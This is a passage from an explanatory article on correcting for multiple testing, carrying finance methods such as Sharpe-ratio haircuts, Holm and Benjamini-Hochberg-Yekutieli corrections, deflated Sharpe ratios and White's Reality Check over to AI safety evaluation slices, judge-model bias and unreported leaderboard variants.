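Most of these checks reanalyzed existing responses or changed the design to isolate a cause. Direct replication, in which other researchers repeat the same test on new responses, is much rarer. The forum experiment on CrowdStrike's claim used different tasks and a different scorer, and either difference could explain its null result. Gupta and colleagues came closer to directly replicating SycEval, keeping its free-form datasets and judging procedure but using other models. They also repeated one of their own conditions, Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, with new responses, and every contrast was within 1 point of the first run. They did not rerun the three conditions in which timing had reversed.

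Gringras has asked for an independent replication because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, did much of the work of building the study's software. Leaving that model out reduces map-reduce's average loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. This check removes the model's scores but not any influence it had on the prompts and scoring code. To rule that out, someone would have to repeat the study with software built another way.

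## How does finance correct for having tried many backtests?

Investment researchers rarely have fresh data for a replication, because they must wait years for the market to produce it. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, give this as their reason for correcting significance tests instead, which gives an answer immediately. All such corrections make it harder for a result to count as significant. If a trading rule is the best of 200, it should be compared with the best of 200 worthless rules, which will look much better than a single worthless rule.

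Correcting for many tests can considerably raise the return a strategy needs to be significant. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, calculated the required return for a strategy with 20 years of monthly returns and an annual volatility of 10%. In a single test at the 5% level, the strategy needs an average return of 4.4% a year. If the test is one of 300, it needs 7.4% or 8.4%, depending on the correction method.

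### The Sharpe ratio haircut

Investors already had an informal correction, which was to cut any backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu replaced this 50% "haircut" with a calculation. The analyst first converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, the average return divided by its standard error. With an annual Sharpe ratio, the t-ratio is the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The analyst then finds the p-value, p, of that t-ratio and adjusts it for N independent tests:

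p(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

p(N) is the probability that at least one of N worthless strategies would do as well as the one observed. The analyst then finds the t-ratio that would give a p-value of p(N) in a single test and converts it back into a Sharpe ratio.

In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns. Its t-ratio is 0.75 × √20, or 3.35, and its p-value is 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a t-ratio of 1.44 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of nearly 60%.

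The result, 0.32, is the Sharpe ratio that would be equally convincing if the analyst had run only one test. It is not a forecast of what the strategy will earn. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) treats that as a separate problem and estimates the true Sharpe ratio of whichever strategy scored highest.

Harvey and Liu also applied the haircut to three well-known stock strategies. One buys shares that are cheap relative to earnings, one buys shares that have recently done well (momentum), and one buys shares that move little with the market (betting against beta). Each also bets against shares of the opposite kind.

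| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-ratio | Haircut for 10 tests | For 50 tests | For 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-to-price | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Strong results lose less because, far out in the tail of the normal distribution, a small drop in the t-ratio multiplies the p-value many times over. Multiplying the p-value by 50 lowers a t-ratio of 7.29 only to about 6.7, but it lowers a t-ratio of 2.99 to about 1.5. Harvey and Liu conclude that halving Sharpe ratios is too lenient for those below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1.

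A longer record raises the t-ratio, as does a higher Sharpe ratio. The figures for betting against beta imply about 87 years of returns, compared with 49.5 for the other two, which partly explains why its haircut is small.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli

The formula for p(N) assumes independent tests, but trading strategies often resemble one another. Harvey and Liu describe three procedures that remain valid under any correlation between tests and illustrate them with six strategies. Five of the six have p-values below 0.05 and would count as significant if each were the only test.

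| Strategy | Unadjusted p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 4 | 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.147 |
| Number below 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by six, and only the first strategy passes. This guarantees a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

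Under Holm's method, which Gupta and colleagues used in their audit of SycEval, the multiplier falls from six for the smallest p-value to one for the largest, and two strategies pass. An adjusted p-value is never lower than the one before it, so strategy 4 fails along with strategy 3. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Once the first strategy passes, either it is a false finding and the error has already happened, or it is real and at most five of the six strategies can be worthless, so a correction for five is enough. Holm never rejects a finding that Bonferroni accepts, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

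Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli instead keeps the false discovery rate to at most 5%. The analyst multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by 6 × 2.45 / i, where 2.45 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6. Then, working up the table from the largest p-value, the analyst lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one below it to match that value. Four strategies pass. Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted, so they give 0.06 for the last two strategies, but the same four pass. The factor of 2.45 makes the procedure valid for any correlation between the tests. The original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure omits it and is valid when the tests are independent or positively dependent.

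The 5% is only an average, so it does not mean that all four findings are probably real. The result is also fragile. The fourth strategy passes because its p-value, 0.0135, is just below its threshold of 0.0136, which means the first three pass too. If its p-value had been 0.0137, none of the six would have passed, including the one that survives Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli is usually the most lenient of the three procedures, but not always.

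Harvey and Liu recommend controlling the false discovery rate in finance. They say that controlling the family-wise error rate suits a space mission, where the failure of one part is catastrophic, but that asset managers can accept some false discoveries if they make more discoveries overall. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, recommend controlling the family-wise error rate instead. They argue that investors usually see only the best strategy from a search, so investors cannot spread their money across all the discoveries and use gains from the good ones to offset losses from the bad. They also point out that a fund manager shares in a strategy's profits but not its losses, and so already has enough reason to avoid missing good strategies.

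Each argument is sound for its own situation. The share of strategies that are false should matter to someone investing in 20 at once, but someone who will pick only one should care whether that one is false.

Strict control of the family-wise error rate can miss real effects. *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) offers a way to miss fewer of them without relaxing the error rate. In a test of three known stock factors, only its algorithm found the profitability factor significant. To gain this power, the analyst has to assume what p-values real effects would produce.

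### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The haircut uses only the t-ratio and the number of tests, and it assumes that returns are normally distributed. Real returns often have more extreme losses than a normal distribution would produce. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), which Bailey and López de Prado proposed, adjusts for this as well as for the search:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) / 4 × SR²) ]

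SR₀ = √V × K(N)

The terms are as follows:

- SR is the Sharpe ratio of the chosen strategy per period (per month, if the returns are monthly).
- T is the number of returns.
- γ₃ is their skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
- γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.
- N is the number of independent trials.
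- V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials.
- K(N) is the expected maximum on a standard normal scale, as in the example with 40 harm categories.
- Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, using the standard normal distribution.

SR₀ is thus the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would have on average. The rest of the formula measures how many standard errors the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio is above SR₀. López de Prado and Lewis call a strategy significant at the 5% level only if its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.95.

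Harvey and Liu's strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75, or 0.2165 per month, and T is 240. If the 200 trials are independent and their monthly Sharpe ratios have a variance of 1/240, about what noise alone would produce, then √V is 0.0645 and K(200) is 2.765, so SR₀ is 0.1785 per month, or 0.62 per year. If returns are normal, the square root in the denominator is 1.012, and the expression in brackets is 0.0380 × 15.46 / 1.012, or 0.58. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.72, well short of 0.95. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, it falls to 0.70.

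The deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold of 0.95 is much stricter than a 5% significance level. A strategy has to exceed the expected maximum by 1.645 standard errors. If all 200 strategies were worthless, the best would do so in only about one search in 1,000. The strategy in the example passes as the best of at most 12 independent trials, but under a one-sided version of the haircut formula it would still be significant as the best of more than 100. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is worthless.

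The deflated Sharpe ratio is not the probability that the strategy has a true edge, although people often read it that way. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing p-values with such probabilities among five common errors. Their restatement, published in a journal as *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), adds Bayesian methods for the false discovery rate. Unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, these methods need an assumption about how common good strategies are.

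### Estimating the effective number of trials

N and V describe the search, so nobody can calculate them from the chosen strategy alone. López de Prado and Lewis say that researchers often hide the number of trials or fail to track it, and that no one can assess the discovery without it. Even a complete count is too high if many trials are nearly identical, since testing a 50-day moving average and then a 51-day one hardly amounts to two independent trials.

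López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number by sorting the trials into clusters:

1. Calculate the correlation, ρ, between the returns of every pair of strategies, and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). Identical strategies are at distance 0 and exact opposites at distance 1.
2. Compare the strategies' full lists of distances. Two strategies are close if they stand in a similar relation to all the others.
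3. Group the strategies with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, trying every number of clusters from two upward and several random starting points.
4. Score each grouping by how much closer strategies are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, and keep the grouping with the highest and most consistent scores.
5. Repeat the procedure on clusters with below-average scores, and keep the new grouping if it is better.
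6. Combine the strategies in each cluster into one portfolio, weighted to minimize its variance. The number of clusters serves as N, and the variance of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios serves as V.

They tested this on simulated sets of 20 to 160 strategies with a known number of clusters, generating 1,000 sets for each setting. The algorithm frequently found the right number, with some outliers. But the simulated strategies formed distinct blocks, and real ones may have no clear boundaries between groups. The algorithm also cannot return a single cluster, so it counts even a set of near-identical strategies as at least two trials.

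Clustering can change the result greatly. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine clusters. The chosen strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.09 per month over 179 months, below the bar of 0.11, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had been treated as independent, with the same variance, the bar would have been about 0.25 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.02.

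The smaller number probably corrects too little, because it doesn't account for selection within each cluster. With 2,304 trials in nine clusters, each cluster holds 256 on average. If 256 worthless strategies have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the best of them will still be 0.9 standard errors above zero on average, about the same as the best of three or four independent trials.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates N differently, from the eigenvalues of the searched parameter settings, which indicate how many independent directions the search covered. A cautious analyst could report the deflated Sharpe ratio for both the full count and the reduced one. If a strategy passes with the full count, the clustering method matters little.

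Some recent studies log every trial automatically so that none go missing. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a single program evaluates and records every candidate strategy. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, also kept such a log while testing whether language models can trade on company news. The number of logged variants determined the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio, and none of their preregistered strategies passed after trading costs. The test covered only seven months, so even a strategy chosen without any search would have needed an annual Sharpe ratio above 2 to be significant.

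### Resampling all strategies together

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, uses the full pattern of correlations, which clustering reduces to one number. According to *QuantCortex* (2026), the test requires the full set of candidate strategies, a benchmark, a performance measure, and returns that the analyst can resample together.

The analyst draws dates at random from the price history, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as long as the original. Drawing blocks of consecutive dates preserves any link between one day's return and the next. Every strategy gets the same dates, so strategies that rose and fell together still do. The analyst then subtracts each strategy's original average return above the benchmark from its new one, which removes any apparent edge and leaves only noise. The analyst records the best result among the strategies and repeats the process thousands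 of times. The p-value is the share of these best results that equal or exceed the best one in the real data.

The advantage over Bonferroni is large when strategies are similar. With 200 independent strategies, the best one needs a t-ratio of about 3.5 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of 0.9, about 2.4 is enough. Bonferroni would still require about 3.5 because it doesn't use the correlation.

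The Reality Check tests only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended it to find all the strategies that do. In their stepdown procedure, the analyst compares every strategy with the level that the best resampled result exceeds only 5% of the time. Strategies above that level count as discoveries. The analyst removes them and repeats the resampling with the rest, which usually lowers the level, until no more strategies pass. The procedure controls the family-wise error rate, at least approximately in large samples. It improves on the Reality Check much as Holm's correction improves on Bonferroni's.

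Bad strategies can make the Reality Check too strict. The subtraction treats each candidate as exactly as good as the benchmark, even one that lost money consistently, so including many losing strategies with erratic returns raises the performance the best strategy needs to pass. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* notes that the later Superior Predictive Ability test is less conservative.

Resampling is also difficult in practice because it requires the returns of every strategy, including the discarded ones, and not just a count of trials. *QuantCortex* had an incomplete trial history, so it reported only results conditional on the strategies it included.

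### Are most published findings in finance false?

Researchers agree that searching inflates results, but they disagree about how many published findings are false. The main dispute concerns factors, which are characteristics of companies or the economy that supposedly explain why some shares earn more than others. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 factors in 313 papers. They considered this an undercount of the tests because they searched mainly the top journals, included few working papers, and could not see factors that were tried but never published. They concluded that a new factor needs a t-ratio above 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0, though they would accept a lower one for factors derived from theory. They also argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

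Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, reached a very different result from 156 portfolios based on published predictors. Correcting for publication bias reduced returns by only 12%. They found a t-ratio of 1.8 sufficient for predictors that survive journal review. They argue that returns vary too much across predictors to be explained by noise.

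*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) makes a simpler argument. A worthless predictor has a t-ratio above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. So if a third of all predictors have t-ratios that large, worthless ones can make up at most 5/33, or 15%, of the significant results. If only 6% of predictors had such t-ratios, worthless ones could make up as much as 5/6, or 83%, of the significant results.

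Nobody knows what share of all the predictors researchers have tried had t-ratios beyond 2, because the failures are unpublished. Chen instead uses a pessimistic estimate from an earlier study, in which he and two colleagues had a computer build 29,000 strategies from accounting data without any theory. Of these, 33% had t-ratios beyond 2. Chen argues that researchers who use theory should succeed at least that often, so at most 15% of published findings are false.

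He then tightens the limit. If all 29,000 strategies were worthless, 38.3% of them would have t-ratios between −0.5 and 0.5. Only 21.5% do, so at most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, can be worthless. This lowers the maximum false share from 15% to 9%.

These figures are based on weighting every company equally, so small companies have a large influence. When Chen weighted companies by market value, only 10.7% of the strategies had t-ratios beyond 2, and the limit on false findings rose to 41%. After adjustment for known factors, the limit was between 20% and 31%. These limits still imply that most findings are true, but they are much less reassuring than 9%.

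The choice of weights also helps explain the poor results of other replications. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) reports that when Hou and colleagues re-ran 452 published anomalies in 2020, 65% failed to reach a t-ratio of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a hurdle that allows for multiple testing. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) notes that this replication weighted companies by value.

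Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "false". Harvey and colleagues reported that 158 of 296 published factors would be false discoveries under Bonferroni. Chen points out that those 158 factors failed the test, and a real effect can fail a strict test. The count also depends heavily on the procedure. Under Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli at the 5% level, 80 of the 296 failed, or 27%, which is less than half.

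Chen also simulated the statistical model that Harvey and colleagues had estimated, which includes unpublished factors. With a t-ratio hurdle of 2.95, about 210 factors passed, and two of them were false. Lowering the hurdle to 2 raised the false share to 9%. Some factors that failed the Bonferroni test had true returns of 0.75% a month or more. This criticism is persuasive because it uses Harvey and colleagues' own model. A t-ratio of 3 may be a sensible requirement for a new factor, but that does not mean most factors below it are false.

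Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) agree with Chen. Dehkordi and colleagues summarize the 2023 paper as finding that most factors replicate once the evidence is aggregated properly, and Chen puts its estimate of the false share at around 10%. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* describes the same work more cautiously, as leaving significant concerns about the robustness of many anomalies.

The optimistic results apply to predictors of share returns and may not extend to other markets. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) tested 108 bond factors in four versions each, and only 26 of the 432 results survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A bigger problem than multiple testing was that some earlier studies had trimmed extreme returns after the fact, using information that no investor had at the time. A stricter p-value threshold does not correct this error, which accounted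 for the entire 0.30% a month that one momentum factor appeared to earn.

A predictor can also be real but of little use. Chen believes that most of the original findings are true, but notes that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs.

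## Can the same correction be applied to safety scores?

Most of the correction can be applied to safety scores, and evaluators have an advantage over investors because they can usually write more prompts. The correction is harder to apply when categories are small, unsafe responses are very rare, prompts resemble each other, or nobody recorded the searches.

### From returns to prompts

Suppose the old and new versions of a model answer the same prompts. Each prompt's "return" is 1 if only the old version's response was unsafe, −1 if only the new version's was, and 0 if both got the same label. The average return over a slice is the gain, or the fall in the unsafe rate. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the returns gives the counterpart of a Sharpe ratio. Multiplying that ratio by the square root of the number of prompts in the slice gives the standardized gain, which is the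 gain divided by its standard error.

| Finance | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Trading rule | Slice, configuration or scoring rule |
| Return in one period, above a benchmark | Difference between the old and new versions' labels on one prompt |
| Series of returns | All the prompts in the slice |
| Sharpe ratio | Average difference divided by its standard deviation |
| t-ratio | Standardized gain |
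| Worthless rule | Slice in which nothing has really changed |

In the example with 40 harm categories, both versions had a true unsafe rate of 10% and each category had 50 prompts. The per-prompt difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error for a category is 0.42/√50, or 6 percentage points. The best category typically gains 13 points by chance, which is a standardized gain of 2.2.

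Some of finance's adjustments have no direct counterpart in safety scores. A label of safe or unsafe has only two values, so the unsafe rate determines the whole distribution. An exact binomial calculation can therefore replace the deflated Sharpe ratio's terms for skewness and kurtosis. Returns can also depend on the previous day's returns, whereas separate prompts have no natural order in time, though prompts can still depend on each other, for example by sharing a template.

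### The threshold for 40 categories

To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 40 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a one-sided p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. That means a gain of 3.0 standard errors, or about 18 points. Without a correction, 10 points would be enough.

Under Harvey and Liu's haircut, a 13-point gain, which is typical for the best of 40 categories by chance alone, falls well short of significance. It is only as convincing as a gain of less than 1 point in a category chosen in advance. A 20-point gain shrinks to about 13 points but remains significant. The deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold of 0.95 would be stricter, requiring a gain of about 23 points.

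Rates based on 50 prompts move in steps of 2 points, so the evaluator has to decide whether an 18-point gain counts. An exact binomial calculation gives a family-wise error rate of 9% if 18 points is enough and 3% if the evaluator requires 20.

The correction prevents most false findings, but with categories this small, the test will rarely detect a real improvement. Even a new version that never gave an unsafe response would improve on the old one by only 10 points. It would show a 20-point gain only if the old version gave unsafe responses at twice its usual rate on the 50 prompts, which happens about 2% of the time. If the true rate fell from 10% to 5%, the evaluator would need about 830 prompts in each category for an 80% chance of detecting the change, or 33,000 in total. A single planned test would need about 340 prompts. These figures assume that the two versions fail independently.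 If they tend to fail on the same prompts, the standard error is smaller and fewer prompts are enough.

### Resampling the largest gain

A single prompt might belong to the slices for fraud, Spanish and role play. Bonferroni ignores such overlap, but resampling takes it into account, as White's Reality Check and Romano and Wolf's stepdown procedure do for similar trading rules:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, showing both versions' labels and every slice the prompt belongs to.
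2. Calculate the standardized gain in each slice.
3. Draw rows at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. If the benchmark has a fixed number of prompts per category, draw that number from each category.
4. Recalculate every slice's gain from this one sample. Subtract the slice's original gain, so that only noise is left, and divide by the new standard error.
5. Record the largest result across all slices.
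6. Repeat this several thousand times. The level that the largest result exceeds in 5% of samples is the threshold. The share of samples in which it equals or exceeds the best real standardized gain is that gain's corrected p-value.
7. Set aside any slices that pass and repeat the procedure with the rest, until no more pass.

Because every slice uses the same draw, the gains of overlapping slices rise and fall together. Suppose an evaluator adds four near-copies of each of the 40 categories, and the gains of a category and its copies have correlations of 0.9. The Bonferroni correction for 200 slices requires a gain of 20.9 points, while resampling would require about 19.8. The reduction is modest because thresholds rise slowly with the number of trials.

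This procedure has trouble with very low unsafe rates. A category in which neither version gave an unsafe response appears to have no noise at all, although zero unsafe responses out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. An alternative is to keep the prompts and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to swap the two versions' labels. If the versions are equally safe, the swapped results are as likely as the real ones, so this test needs no normal approximation. It also shows how little evidence a small category can hold. Under a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, at least ten prompts in a category must have different labels for the two versions, and if there are exactly ten, all of them must favor the new version. (The chance of ten coin tosses all landing the same chosen way is 1 in 1,024. For nine it is 1 in 512, which isn't low enough.)

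Prompts made from the same template cause a more serious error. Suppose each category has ten templates with five prompts each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the gain is then three times (1 + 4 × 0.5) what it would be for independent prompts, which raises the true standard error from 6 points to 10.4. An evaluator who still assumes 6 points and requires a gain of 18 will find at least one false gain about 81% of the time, even after correcting for all 40 tests.

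The remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single prompts, much as finance researchers resample blocks of consecutive dates. Researchers who swap labels also have to swap them for whole templates. But ten templates are too few to estimate the noise well. Writing more templates would help much more than writing more versions of the same ones.

### How much of the winning gain is real?

A significance test does not correct the size of the reported gain. The closest existing tool for that is *SOTA or Luck?*, which adjusts leaderboard scores for the luck involved in reaching a given rank. It starts from a table of N tasks and every model's score on each one. From this it draws B samples of m tasks, with m smaller than N, and ranks the models again in each sample. The adjustment for rank k is

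b(k) = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ [s*(k) − s(k)]

where s*(k) is the sample score of whichever model ranks k-th in that sample, s(k) is the same model's score on the full benchmark, and the sum runs over all B samples. The bracket measures how much a model's luck in the sample helped it reach that rank. Smaller samples are noisier, so the square root scales the result back to the full benchmark.

The samples are smaller because the original ranking already partly reflects luck. If two equally good models happen to be 1 point apart, resampling at full size treats too much of that gap as real. Smaller samples add noise, which makes such gaps matter less. The paper uses samples of m = N^0.9 tasks, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500.

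The 0.9-point adjustment mentioned earlier is for the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has 500 software problems and 173 entries. Seven of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest is for a set of 50 instruction-following tasks, the same number as in each harm category in the example.

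To check the method, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half, and rescored the winner on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's mean error had an average size of 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. The method did worst on the 50 instruction-following tasks, which left only 25 in each half. The error there fell from 7.83 points to 3.22.

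The method can also correct too much. In a simulation of two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, the better one nearly always won, so selection inflated the winning score by less than 0.01 points, but the adjustment still subtracted 0.18. The size of the adjustment can also depend heavily on whether tasks are treated as independent. When the researchers treated 114 customer-service tasks as three groups instead of as independent tasks, the adjustment for first place rose from 0.18 points to 1.05, although three groups are too few for a reliable estimate.

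*SOTA or Luck?* corrects a ranking of models, which differs from a ranking of slices. All models on a leaderboard answer the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. Separate harm categories contain different prompts, so the chance errors in their scores are independent. Slices also vary in size, but the adjustment depends only on rank. A slice of 20 prompts would therefore lose as many points for ranking first as a slice of 500, although chance probably explains more of the smaller slice's gain. An evaluator could reduce this problem by dividing each gain by its standard error before ranking, then multiplying the adjustment by each slice's standard error to convert it back into points.

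The paper's theory also assumes groups of models with equal true scores. That would describe unsafe rates poorly, because some topics are harder than others. It is more plausible for gains, since a change to a model may well help many categories equally or help none.

A method from clinical trials is designed for subgroups. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, consider a researcher who searches a trial for the patients most harmed by a treatment. The researcher first lists the candidate subgroups, such as every combination of up to two conditions on age and tumor size, and finds the winner, the subgroup that appears most harmed. The method then gives each patient a random weight, applies the same weights to every subgroup, and finds the winner again, repeating this thousands of times. The average amount by which the random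 weights raise the winner's effect is an estimate of the selection bias, which the method subtracts. The same draws give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about which subgroup would win.

León and Anderson tested this on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect in one subgroup and helped everyone else. They used three methods to search for a subgroup that the treatment harmed, and measured the harm with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly treated and untreated patients have the outcome. Without correction, the reported ratio was 57% to 63% too high on average. After correction, it was within 10% of the true value.

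However, the searches falsely declared a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of the simulated trials. The correction does not lower these rates, because it adjusts the size of a finding only after someone has decided to report it. An evaluator would need the resampled threshold to decide whether a slice stands out, and a correction like this one to estimate by how much.

Two of the method's conditions matter for safety evaluations. First, the list of candidate slices has to stay fixed. An evaluator who reads the unsafe responses, groups them into themes and then tests those themes breaks this condition, because different responses would have produced different themes. The correction doesn't account for that part of the search. Second, the evaluator must rank slices by the same number they will report. They would break this condition if they chose the slice with the largest fall in percentage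 points and then reported that its unsafe responses fell by two thirds, which is a relative fall.

Neither method would remove all of the chance gain in the 40-category example, because both start from the observed gains, in which luck has already put some categories ahead. When all candidates are truly equal, León and Anderson's theory implies that their correction removes about 71% of the bias on average, or 9 of the 13 points. By a similar calculation, the method in *SOTA or Luck?* would remove about 10 points if the evaluator drew 33 of the 50 prompts in each category. Much smaller samples would remove more, but they would correct too much if one category really had improved more than the rest, and the evaluator cannot know in advance whether one has.

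### Small samples and biased judges

Resampling works best with many prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items to find out which statistical methods remain reliable. The simulations covered pass-or-fail labels, continuous scores and five-point ratings, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo built the resulting recommendations into evalstats, a free package that chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

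Bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, were too narrow in almost every case. For two models' pass-or-fail results on the same items, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. An adjusted formula by Bonett and Price did better. It also had better worst-case coverage and a better false positive rate than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues had recommended for such data.

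For families of tests, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's procedure, but only with at least 30 items. Arawjo's other recommendation is Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. If models A and B differ, model C cannot equal both, so fewer of the remaining comparisons can be false findings. The simulated families compared several models or prompts on the same items. Harm categories have no such links, since one can improve whatever happens in the others, so Shaffer's procedure has no advantage over Holm's for them.

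A larger problem is that the labels usually come from a judge model. Researchers often check the judge against human ratings and, if the two mostly agree, run their tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false positives. For five-point ratings, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias toward one model's style becomes statistically significant. For pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

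Correcting for 40 tests would not help, because the judge's preference is not a chance result. Arawjo instead uses prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's labels with a smaller random sample of human labels. The simplest version takes the judge's unsafe rate on all prompts and adds the human rate on the sample minus the judge's rate on that same sample. A refined version gives a poor judge less weight. In simulations with no true effect, nine standard tests corrected this way kept their false-positive rates close to the intended level, as long as the human-labeled sample was random.

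The package requires at least 15 human-labeled items for each correction, so correcting 40 categories separately would take at least 600 prompts, with two responses to label for each. A single correction for the whole benchmark would need fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge is equally biased on every topic.

### Trials that nobody reported

Every correction so far requires knowing what the evaluator tried, but evaluators rarely publish this. The best-documented case of this problem comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two responses from anonymous models. It measures general preference rather than safety, but it has the same selection problem.

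*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested several variants of a model on the leaderboard it studied and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the variant Meta made public then took second place.

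To find out whether luck alone could affect scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but they report the result inconsistently. In one passage they write that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that 20 variants raise it by about 50.

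LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants. It also points out that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. In its own simulation, selection added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and the bias disappeared as new votes arrived. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up two effects. Some variants are truly better, and a leaderboard is meant to find them. Only the part of the winning score that comes from luck is a bias.

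The technical objection is sound, and the 100-point figure should not be used as an estimate of bias. But the complaint still holds when margins of error overlap, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores for equally good models benefits from the noise. The margins for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. That is much less than 100 points, but more than the gap that had four models in it.

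New votes remove the bias if they replace the lucky ones or greatly outnumber them. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Publishing every score would help more in correcting the results, because it would show how many trials there were and how much their scores varied. Most fixed safety benchmarks have no steady supply of new votes, and a developer can run them privately any number of times.

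When the number of trials is unknown, a reader can divide 0.05 by a finding's p-value to get the number of trials at which the finding would stop being significant under Bonferroni. In the 40-category example, an 18-point gain would remain significant for up to about 37 trials and a 24-point gain for up to about 1,580. The reader then has to judge whether the developer could have tried that many. *SOTA or Luck?* also doesn't account for unreported trials, since it adjusts only for the entries on the leaderboard.

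### Choosing the family

Even with a full record, someone has to decide which trials to correct together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give different advice to users with different Chilean names. It used nine kinds of task and three models, and compared names by gender and by social status. That makes 54 comparisons for each of several measures of the responses.

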